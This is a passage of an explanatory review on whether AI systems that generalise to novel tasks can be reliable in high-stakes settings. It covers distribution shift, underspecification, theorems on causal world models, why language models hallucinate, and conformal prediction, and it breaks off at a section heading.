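# Generalisation to novel tasks and the reliability of AI systems in high-stakes use

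## What generalisation and reliability mean, and why they might conflict

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A spam filter generalises when it catches a message that nobody had sent before. Reliability is the extent to which a system does what people intend, consistently and predictably, under the conditions of its use. The two rarely conflict in a narrow program such as a spam filter, because it handles only email. Systems built on large language models accept requests in ordinary language on almost any subject, and people increasingly use them in high-stakes settings, where one error can cause serious or irreversible harm. People disagree about whether generalising well makes such a system more or less reliable.

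### Three degrees of novelty

A new example of a familiar task is the mildest kind of novelty. For instance, a model trained to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays receives an X-ray of a new patient, taken on the same hospital scanner as its training images. A familiar task under changed conditions is more novel. The same model might receive X-rays from another hospital, where the scanner produces different contrast and the patients are older. Researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the cases used in training or testing and the cases the system receives in use. A novel task, which is a kind of task the system never trained on, is the most novel of the three. An example is the question of whether the patient may fly home on Friday, which a language model will answer but the X-ray model has no way to.

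The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines an out-of-distribution failure as one on "inputs, environments, or tasks not encountered during training". This definition covers all three degrees, but it helps to distinguish them because a good score on fresh X-rays from one hospital supports a claim about that hospital, a much weaker claim about the next hospital, and no claim about travel advice.

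Researchers could once check whether a task was novel simply by looking through the training images. Almost nobody can do this for large language models, whose training data contain an immense number of examples from across the internet. Bengio and colleagues describe disclosure about those data as limited and inconsistent, partly because developers are protecting trade secrets. One known result is data contamination, where a model is tested on questions it was trained on and so scores too high. Even full disclosure would not quite settle whether a task is novel, because a puzzle may appear in the data in another language, with different names, or as a worked solution on a forum, and it is a judgement call whether that makes the test version familiar. A correct answer to a strange question could therefore mean that the model worked it out or that it reproduced something close to the answer,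 and we would expect different results on the next strange question depending on which is true.

### Language models, instruction tuning and agents

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, change during training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed text through the network, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The weights come to encode whatever patterns help prediction, rather than rules of grammar or pharmacology written by developers. As a result, developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour or anticipate how it will fail. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly,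 so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a base model into one that answers requests as people want. Developers show the model examples of good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right. The resulting instruction-tuned model can follow instructions, meaning that it does what a request in ordinary language asks, including its conditions and limits, at least much of the time. A user can therefore create a new task by typing a sentence, whereas a new task for the X-ray model required engineers, new data and presumably new tests.

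An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. Developers surround a language model with software that gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The model outputs an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as input, and the loop repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. This gives people fewer chances to step in before an error does damage. Errors can also accumulate. If a task has 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and the agent can't recover from any error, it will complete the whole task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Agents can often recover from errors, so the real rate may be higher, but a high success rate per step can still mean a much lower one for the whole task.

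### The parts of reliability

Bengio and colleagues' chapter on malfunctions defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Their glossary uses a stricter definition, under which a reliable system will "consistently perform its intended function under the conditions for which it was designed". This stricter definition follows an older engineering tradition, described by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, that defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Anyone computing that probability must first specify what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will face, and which conditions are permitted.

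All of this is unsettled for AI agents. It is unclear whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. A general assistant has no specified operating limit like a pump's rated pressure, and nobody can list the web pages, tools and requests it will encounter. The software and data around it also keep changing.

An AI system's operating domain, the equivalent of the rated pressure, is the set of stated conditions in which the system is meant to work and has passed tests. Developers of self-driving cars rely on such domains, and one might be "motorways, daylight, no snow". Experts have traditionally written these descriptions by hand, early in development, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), which offers a mathematical method for deriving them from data. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and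 Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the practice to general AI systems. According to the paper, most assessments audit a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. This omission matters because, on the stricter definition, a system without stated conditions cannot be called reliable or unreliable.

Meanwhile, researchers can measure behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues do this with twelve metrics, and illustrate one of them with an airline's customer-service agent that handles refund requests. The same example can illustrate every part of reliability.

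Consistency means getting the same result when the same task runs again. If the agent receives one request five times under identical conditions and approves it three times, it is inconsistent, and two customers with the same claim may get different treatment. Robustness means continuing to perform well when wording, tools or surroundings change. The agent should reach the same decision whether the customer writes "please refund my booking" or "can't travel, want my money back", and it should still do so after the airline's database changes its date format.

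Suppose the agent also reports how confident it is. Calibration means that its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success, so about nine in ten of the decisions it marks as 90% certain should be right. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to the cases that succeed than to the cases that fail. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% on every request is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the airline find the bad decisions. Abstention, which means declining to act or passing the case to a person, depends on discrimination. With good discrimination, the airline can automate the more confident half of the decisions and send the rest to a clerk, even if the percentages are inaccurate.

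Reliability also depends on how severe the failures are, which accuracy doesn't measure. Two refund agents may each get one case in five wrong, but one misspells names on confirmation emails while the other pays strangers and cancels the wrong family's flights.

Reliability is worth considering separately from capability as long as a system makes errors. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate system would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report full confidence every time, but they point out that a lower accuracy score doesn't show whether failures are predictable. If an agent always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, its operator can identify the other 40% and avoid using the agent for them, which isn't possible when the agent has a 60% chance of success on every task. Measurement is still needed to find out how far consistency and other aspects of reliability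 improve as capability grows.

### What high stakes demand

Some industries set numerical limits on the probability of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on the systems of large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ties the allowed probability of each failure condition to its consequences.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
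|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly reduced safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

The limit of one in a billion for catastrophic aircraft failures dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one in 10 million for all system failures together. Checking the total proved impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, giving 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight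 hour. The figure therefore applies to each listed failure condition, and the FAA states that it is not a goal for accident rates. Meeting it is also insufficient, because no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

Factories and railways use a comparable scale. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, describes the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems and automatic train stops. Equipment that has to act once a year or less must fail on fewer than one demand in 10 to meet the lowest level, and on fewer than one in 10,000 to meet the highest. Equipment in frequent or continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours to meet the highest level.

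Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. One failure in 10 falls just short of even the lowest of the four levels, though the comparison is rough because many failed tasks endanger nobody. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that no combination of methods yet ensured the reliability that critical domains require. Models have become much more capable since, but the reliability targets concern rare failures, and an average score gives very little information about those.

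It is also unclear which standard of reliability applies to an AI system that takes over a judgement from a pilot or a nurse, because the system is equipment doing a person's job. The FAA sets numerical limits for equipment but considers it infeasible to put probabilities on the errors of flight crews, and it handles their training and workload by other means.

### Two opposing claims

On one view, adaptability is itself a form of safety, because designers cannot foresee everything. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) says that no training will cover every situation for machines that act in the physical world. In a situation its script doesn't cover, a system that can only follow the script will either stop or apply the wrong rule, while an adaptable one has a chance of responding well. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research agent whose search service returns an error halfway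 through a task. A good agent tries again, switches to another search engine, and notes in its report that a source was missing. They also grant that an agent that rigidly repeats the same steps may cope less well with obstacles, so flexibility could require some inconsistency. Aviation already relies on people to adapt. The FAA lets manufacturers count on the crew to deal with certain failures, provided the task is reasonable.

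The opposing view begins from the same fact. If nobody foresaw a situation, nobody tested the system in it. A narrow program's inability to proceed acts as a crude safety limit. A general system lacks that limit and keeps producing fluent answers well outside the range where anyone has checked them. *Assured autonomy* (2025) makes this argument about generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or plans. Such models generate likely continuations of patterns in their data, whereas running a power grid or a supply chain requires actions that respect hard constraints and hold up in the rare, correlated events that do society the most harm. The paper quotes Cummings's 2025 verdict that generative AI "is simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". Developers now also train models on whether their answers pass a check, which somewhat weakens the argument from how models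 learn, but the worry about rare events does not depend on models learning by imitation.

On this second view, users' trust makes the problem worse. Bengio and colleagues note that people tend to accept confident-sounding output without scrutiny. When a system does well on a hundred ordinary cases, its users come to trust it, and they then extend that trust to unusual cases, where it has no basis.

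Both claims can be true of the same system. For example, a hospital might use an assistant built on a language model to help nurses rank emergency patients by urgency. A man arrives with pain low on the left side of his abdomen, and his notes mention situs inversus, a rare condition in which the internal organs are mirrored. With a fixed checklist that links appendicitis to pain on the right, he would rank low. The assistant, whose training text included medical literature, connects the mirrored organs with a left-sided appendix and ranks him as urgent, even though no developer planned for his case.

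An hour later, a tourist gives the brand name of the tablets she takes. In her country, that name refers to a different drug from the one sold locally. The assistant assumes she means the local drug and gives wrong advice, written as fluently as before. No test covered this patient's situation either. The nurse, who saw the assistant catch the appendicitis, trusts the advice and does not look the drug up.

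Which claim outweighs the other depends on the numbers. In an invented example, a hospital sees 20 such unusual patients a month, and an overworked doctor without the assistant would misjudge three of them. The hospital gains if the assistant misjudges two, but loses if it misjudges five and nobody notices. It also gains if the assistant misjudges five but flags four of those cases as doubtful, and the doctor corrects most of them. The severity of the remaining errors could reverse any of these results.

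Several kinds of evidence are relevant to those quantities. Theory can help identify when success on old cases carries over to new ones, and statistics can show how much testing is needed to check a target failure rate. Controlled experiments deliberately vary the novelty of the task or the instructions, while repeated runs reveal inconsistency that a single score hides. Records from hospitals and roads show how often errors occur in real cases, and studies of users show whether people such as nurses check the system's output. Incident reports document the worst failures but seldom record how many cases went well.

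## Theory: when performance carries over to new conditions

The simplest guarantee in machine learning applies only when the test cases and the cases in use are random draws from the same source. A model that errs on 2% of a large test will then err on about 2% of cases in use. This condition fails at a new hospital or with a new kind of request, so any claim about the error rate there needs a further assumption that connects the old cases to the new ones.

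### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose each patient is described by three yes-or-no symptoms, so there are only eight kinds of patient. A model has learned the right diagnosis, sick or healthy, for six of them. The other two kinds could have any of four combinations of diagnoses. If all four are equally likely, every method of guessing gets one of the two right on average, whether it continues the pattern in the six known cases or reverses it.

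Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this, now called a no-free-lunch theorem. All learning algorithms make equally many mistakes on cases outside the training data when their mistakes are averaged evenly over every possible set of right answers. It follows that, on this average, choosing the algorithm that does best on held-back data, the standard practice known as cross-validation, works no better than choosing the one that does worst.

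The weak point of Wolpert's theorem is that it averages evenly over all possible worlds. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and neural networks tend to learn rules with that kind of structure. The paper measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Fewer than one in 1,000 possible lists of answers can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the list itself. Wolpert's average is therefore almost entirely over worlds in which there is nothing to learn, whereas real diagnoses depend on physiology, which has patterns.

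This explains why models can generalise at all, but it doesn't show that a given model has learned the pattern that will hold in a new hospital.

### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, spelled out what such a claim depends on. They considered a model that sorts cases into two classes, trained in one setting and used in another. Leaving aside sampling error, their result is:

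error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + distance between the settings + λ

An ordinary test measures the error in the old setting. Any two rules that the training could have produced disagree at some rate in each setting, and the distance is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires no correct answers, because we can tell that two rules disagree without knowing which is right. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves across both settings.

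The proof is short. In the new setting, the model can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. The distance between the settings limits how much more often they disagree in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, they disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Suppose the pneumonia model misreads 2% of X-rays at its own hospital. For any two candidate rules, the share of X-rays on which they disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between that hospital and a second one. The rule with the lowest combined error would misread 0.4% of X-rays at the first hospital and 0.6% at the second, so λ is 1%. The model's error at the second hospital is then at most 2% + 10% + 1% = 13%, though it could be 2% or lower.

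In practice the bound is often too loose to certify anything, because the distance depends on the worst pair of rules, however implausible they are. Suppose each hospital prints its name in the corner of its X-rays and the network is flexible enough to read it. The network could then represent either of two rules that always agree at the first hospital and always disagree at the second. The distance is therefore 100%, and the bound allows for an error rate of 100% at the second hospital, even if the model works well there. Larger networks can represent more such pairs, so the bound tends to be loosest for the most capable models.

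λ has a different problem. Nobody can estimate it without correct answers from the new setting, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough of those wouldn't need to carry over a model from the old one.

They tested the theory on Amazon reviews, training models partly on reviews of other products, such as books, to tell favourable reviews of clothing from unfavourable ones. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The theorem also adds an allowance for estimating the distance from a limited sample. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind and 95% confidence, that allowance is about 9.7, which as a limit on an error rate is 970%. Reducing the allowance to 1% would take about 12 billion reviews of each kind.

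The estimated distances were still useful for comparison, since models trained on more distant products made more errors. A hospital could use such distances to decide which of several new sites to test first.

So far, the task has been familiar and only the conditions have changed. A novel task changes what counts as a right answer, so there may be no single rule that does well on both the old task and the new one. If no such rule exists, λ is large and the bound allows almost any error on the new task.

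### Equal scores, different models

A small λ means some rule works in both settings, but training may return a different one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. The choice among these models is arbitrary, yet they may behave very differently after a shift.

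Underspecification differs from the familiar problem of misleading data. A skin-cancer model may come to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles, because the marks do predict cancer in the training images. Every model trained the same way on those images should then have the same defect. With underspecification, a defect may appear in only some of the models trained the same way.

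Epidemics provide a simple example. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose they grow at 0.2 per day. Each infected person might infect 0.3 others a day and stay infectious for 10 days (0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2), or infect 1.2 others a day and stay infectious for one day (1.2 − 1/1 = 0.2). Both explanations fit the early data equally well. But the standard epidemic model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues simulated this kind of forecast and got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting guess for how long people stay infectious.

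To check for the same problem in real systems, the researchers trained each system many times, changing only details that shouldn't matter. Usually they changed the random seed, a number that determines things like the network's starting weights. They confirmed that the copies scored alike on the ordinary test, then compared them on changed data.

Fifty trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the corrupted ones. Thirty copies of a larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, scored 86.2% on the ordinary test, and their scores also diverged on some types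 of corruption.

The medical experiments used systems intended for real clinics:

- **Eye disease.** Ten copies of a model looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Their accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras and clearly different calibration on the new one.
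- **Skin conditions.** Ten copies of another model varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. For one type the variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03).
- **Kidney injury.** Fifteen models predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and spread apart. Two copies that differed only in their seed changed many of their decisions, mostly at different points in patients' stays.
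- **Genetic risk.** The researchers built 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from genes, using data from mostly British volunteers. The scores did about equally well on other British participants, but this said little about how they did on non-British ones (rank correlation 0.135).

The kidney and genetic results are the most convincing of these. The new camera supplied only 287 images, and the skin result could easily be chance because it is one of four comparisons. All the models were small and specialised by today's standards. But larger networks can have the same problem, because it arises whenever different models score equally well on the ordinary test. A developer who retrains a model should therefore repeat the tests on changed data, even if the ordinary score is the same.

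In the kidney study, a version of the model trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so the dependence on them was unnecessary. It may therefore be possible to add the right constraint without reducing accuracy on ordinary tests, provided somebody knows which constraint to add.

### What coping with many shifts requires

One way to constrain a model is to require it to work in many settings. A model that has to work at 20 hospitals has fewer ways to succeed than a model that has to work at one. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned to cope with a very large set of changes.

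They describe the world as a set of variables that cause one another. Smoking might affect infection, for instance, and infection might cause fever. A causal model records which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. Unlike a table of correlations, it also predicts what happens when somebody intervenes, say by curing the infection. The theorem has four main premises:

- The agent's decision doesn't itself alter the environment. Assigning a patient to a risk group qualifies, but treating the patient doesn't.
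- The best decision depends on the environment, so some changes call for a different decision.
- The agent receives a description of what has changed and has to respond without retraining.
- It does well under every "local intervention", meaning a change to a variable that doesn't depend on the others, and under every random mixture of such changes.

If the agent always makes the best decision under these conditions, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the true causal model of everything that affects its score. This holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions are those where the probabilities happen to cancel out exactly. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall, and may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct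 causal model is enough to find good decisions after a known change.

The proof works by finding the point at which the best decision changes. Suppose the agent flags patients who may have an infection, and a missed infection is four times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging is then worthwhile whenever the chance of infection is above 20%. To work out the infection rate from the agent's decisions alone, an investigator tells the agent that a random share of patients has had a treatment that always clears the infection, and gradually raises that share. If the agent stops flagging when the share reaches 50%, then half the original infection rate equals 20%, so the original rate was 40%. She then repeats this after telling the agent that every patient has been made a smoker. If the agent stops flagging at a different share, smoking affects infection. By asking enough questions of this kind, she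 can recover the whole causal model.

The theorem supports generality against the common objection that AI systems only reproduce correlations in their training data, because it shows that correlations alone can't produce success under so many interventions. But it is hard to apply, because its premise is success under all the changes, which nobody can observe. A good record on 50 changes is weaker evidence, though Richens and Everitt expect that it would still imply some causal knowledge.

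Training data may show that smoking and infection go together without showing which causes the other. The theorem also implies that if a training method's assumptions do not establish this either, the method cannot guarantee an agent that copes with every such change.

### Many goals in one environment

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result about instructions. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. An agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The theorem shows that anyone can extract a predictive model of the environment from the agent's choices. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

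√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a bet. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with some unknown probability. Its goal is to make one of two predictions about 100 pushes come true, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. If its choice switches from "more" to "at most" as k is raised to about 70, the door opens roughly 70% of the time.

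Longer goals require a more accurate model, and an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a model at all. The formula also allows an agent to know little about rare events, which are often the ones that matter most in high-stakes use. If an agent handles goals of up to 51 steps with δ = 0.1, its error is at most about 10.5 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50%. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the formula permits an error of about 0.67 points, more than six times the probability. The theorem therefore allows for an agent that treats the event as impossible. To guarantee an error of at most half the true probability, the agent would have to handle goals of nearly 9,000 steps.

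Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered accurate models of the environment from their agents, and the average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. Yet every agent failed completely on some goals, despite good average performance and substantial knowledge of the environment.

From the two theorems together, they also conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, an agent could carry out any instruction on its usual ward without having learned which of two simultaneous changes causes the other, but it would need to know this if a new treatment altered one of them. Following a wide range of instructions well therefore does not show that a system can cope with a distribution shift.

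The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and meets a standard on every goal the theorem relies on. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Agents that do well only on average must still encode an approximate model of their environment. If they see only part of it, they also need a memory that distinguishes situations with different likely outcomes. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations when its goals never test the difference.

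### Testing on many tasks

Testing on a broad range of tasks might also help evaluators. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure how widely a model performs well rather than how intelligent it is. They support this with a theorem that averaging results over n tasks estimates future performance about √n times more accurately than testing on one.

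Suppose a model's success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the limited number of questions adds 4 points of noise to each task's score. If we estimate the model's average over all tasks from its score on a single task, the typical error is about 20 points. Averaging the scores from 25 independent tasks reduces it to about 4 points.

But the proof doesn't establish Dhar and colleagues' conclusion that the error shrinks as 1/√(nm), where m is the number of questions per task. An intermediate step contains a term that depends only on the number of tasks, so adding questions to each task doesn't reduce it. In the example, a hundred times as many questions per task would reduce the error from about 4.1 points to 4.0, whereas their formula implies a tenfold reduction. An evaluator with a limited budget should usually add tasks before adding questions.

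The theorem also assumes that tasks are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and neither assumption fits how people test and use AI systems. Benchmark tasks come in families, such as several tests of programming or of school mathematics. If the 25 tasks formed five families whose members always succeeded or failed together, they'd count as only five independent tasks, and the typical error would be about 9 points. Evaluators also choose tasks that are easy to mark, while users bring whatever they need done. As models improve, users give them harder work, so the distribution of tasks shifts partly because of the models' earlier success. Dhar and colleagues present breadth as a way of handling such drift, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

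Even a perfect estimate would only be of an average. They acknowledge that two systems may have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

### What remains in use

Together, the theorems imply that a system must have encoded something true about the world if it does well across many changes and long tasks. This can help it in situations that nobody tested. How much it helps depends on whether the new situation draws on what the earlier tasks required, and on whether the system has the information to recognise what has changed.

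The two emergency patients from the earlier example differ in whether the assistant had a description of the change. The man's notes recorded that his organs were mirrored, so causal knowledge of anatomy was enough to rank him correctly. The assistant had no information that the tourist's tablets contained a different drug, so even perfect knowledge of pharmacology would have led to the same wrong advice unless the assistant had also asked where she bought them.

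Other assumptions fail for ordinary reasons. Hospitals change their software and drug suppliers, so the environment isn't stationary. An assistant sees the patient's notes but not the patient. Its advice affects what nurses check, which changes the cases that reach it later. An agent that acts directly changes its surroundings even more.

The 13% bound in the worked example is also 1,300 times the limit for the highest safety level in IEC 61508, which is one failure in 10,000 demands. To meet that limit through the bound, a developer would have to show that the old error, the distance and λ add up to less than 0.01%. Since λ depends on the right answers in the new setting, the developer would need a very large number of checked cases from that setting, and could use them to measure the error directly.

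## What can be guaranteed before deployment

Developers who want to guarantee something about an AI system before its release have three main options. They can have it decline doubtful cases, test it until frequent failures become implausible, or restrict the conditions in which it operates. All three rely on future cases resembling the ones developers tested.

### When a system should decline

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining earns nothing. If a system's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the system should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. Ten answers, each with an 80% chance of being right, would earn about 8 points and lose about 18.

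Declining to answer often does harm too. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and passing the case to an overworked doctor loses one, then answering is better whenever p − 9(1 − p) is greater than −1, where p is the probability of being right. The threshold therefore drops from 90% to 80%. If a mistake instead cancels out 9,999 right answers and declining loses nothing, the system needs 99.99% confidence to answer.

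The rule works only if p is the actual chance of being right. Suppose a triage assistant reports 95% confidence for a kind of patient it has not been tested on, but is right for only 70% of them. It will answer and lose an average of two points per patient. A test on old cases can't establish that the assistant's calibration will hold on new ones.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use both stages of training to explain why language models so often state falsehoods instead of declining to answer.

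In pre-training, a model learns to match the text it receives. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that matches this text well will usually make errors, even if the text contains none. The proof links producing statements to the easier task of judging them. Imagine a test with equal numbers of true statements and randomly chosen false ones. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, set at one divided by the number of possible false statements. Their bound is:

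error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often statements above the cutoff occur in the training text and how often the model produces them. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

The bound follows from where the model puts its probability. If the model classifies a false statement as true, it has given that statement a probability above the cutoff, so it will sometimes produce it. If it classifies a true statement as false, it produces that statement too rarely, and the missing probability goes to other statements, mostly false ones when false statements greatly outnumber true ones. The factor of two arises because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

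Birthdays are a clear example, because no pattern links a name to a date and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating what is missing from a sample. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of further questions will concern people whose birthday never appears. A calibrated base model outputs "I don't know" only about as often as the training text does, so nearly all of its answers to those questions will be wrong.

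The model's error rate should therefore be at least about 20%, minus allowances for sampling. With a billion birthday statements, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 19%. With a million, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. Kalai and Vempala had earlier proved a simpler version, without questions or the option of admitting ignorance, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

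The bound applies only to calibrated base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and declines everything else never hallucinates, and further training can make a language model behave more like this. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the rule above with c = 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence needed to justify answering, for example a 9-point penalty and a threshold of 90%.

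These scoring rules certainly create an incentive to guess. It is less clear how much hallucination this incentive explains, because Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under both kinds of grading. Their theory also excludes errors that depend on facts not given in the question, such as the country where the tourist bought her tablets.

### Ranges and lists with a guaranteed hit rate

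Conformal prediction is a way to promise a hit rate without trusting the model's own confidence. The system gives a range or a list instead of a single answer, and the range or list contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe a common version called split conformal prediction. A hospital that wants to predict how many days patients will stay could use it as follows:

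1. Train a model on some past patients.
2. Run the model on 99 other past patients and record how many days each prediction was off.
3. Sort these 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 2.5 days. In general, with n patients and a target of 1 − α, take the error whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus 2.5 days.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. In that case, the range contains the right answer. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces uselessly wide ranges. According to *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025), the hit rate, known as coverage, exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1) if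 no two errors are equal. Here n is the number of other patients, so the limit is one percentage point.

The same method can produce lists of possible diagnoses. A hospital could act when the list contains only one diagnosis and call a doctor when it contains several. But the 90% is an average over all patients, and *Robust Validation* (2020) points out that it isn't guaranteed for patients with particular characteristics. The lists could include the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for only 45% of the rest. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the lists with one diagnosis, which are the ones the hospital would act on.

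The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. Violations are "all too common", according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025). Barber and colleagues give an example from data on electricity use in Australia, where prediction ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so far less often for a substantial period.

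They also prove a limit on the loss of coverage, which depends on the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. If the cases are independent and the distance is 5 percentage points, the bound allows coverage to fall from 90% to about 80%. Giving recent cases more weight can reduce the loss when conditions drift gradually, and it kept coverage close to 90% on the electricity data. But calculating the distance in advance requires knowing the distribution of future cases.

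Developers can fully correct for some shifts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how to do this when only the mix of inputs changes, such as the ages of patients, or only the mix of right answers. The developer has to know how much more or less common each kind of case has become, and then weights the old cases to match. Developers can't make this correction if the relationship between inputs and right answers changes in an unknown way, as when a brand name refers to a different drug.

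### Recognising unfamiliar cases

A system could also decline cases that look unfamiliar, but its detector has to learn to recognise them from familiar cases alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that this is impossible to learn in some settings and identifies conditions under which it is possible. It also notes that the premises of the impossibility theorems may not hold in some practical cases.

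*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is more optimistic. Roughly, the strict definition of learnability requires one amount of training data to be enough for every problem of a given type. If the amount can depend on the problem, several of the negative results become positive. This is of limited help to someone who needs a guarantee before release, because they may not know how much data their problem requires.

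No detector can flag an unfamiliar case that looks exactly like a familiar one. For instance, the tourist's question about her tablets would have been ordinary if a local patient had asked it.

### How many tests a low failure rate requires

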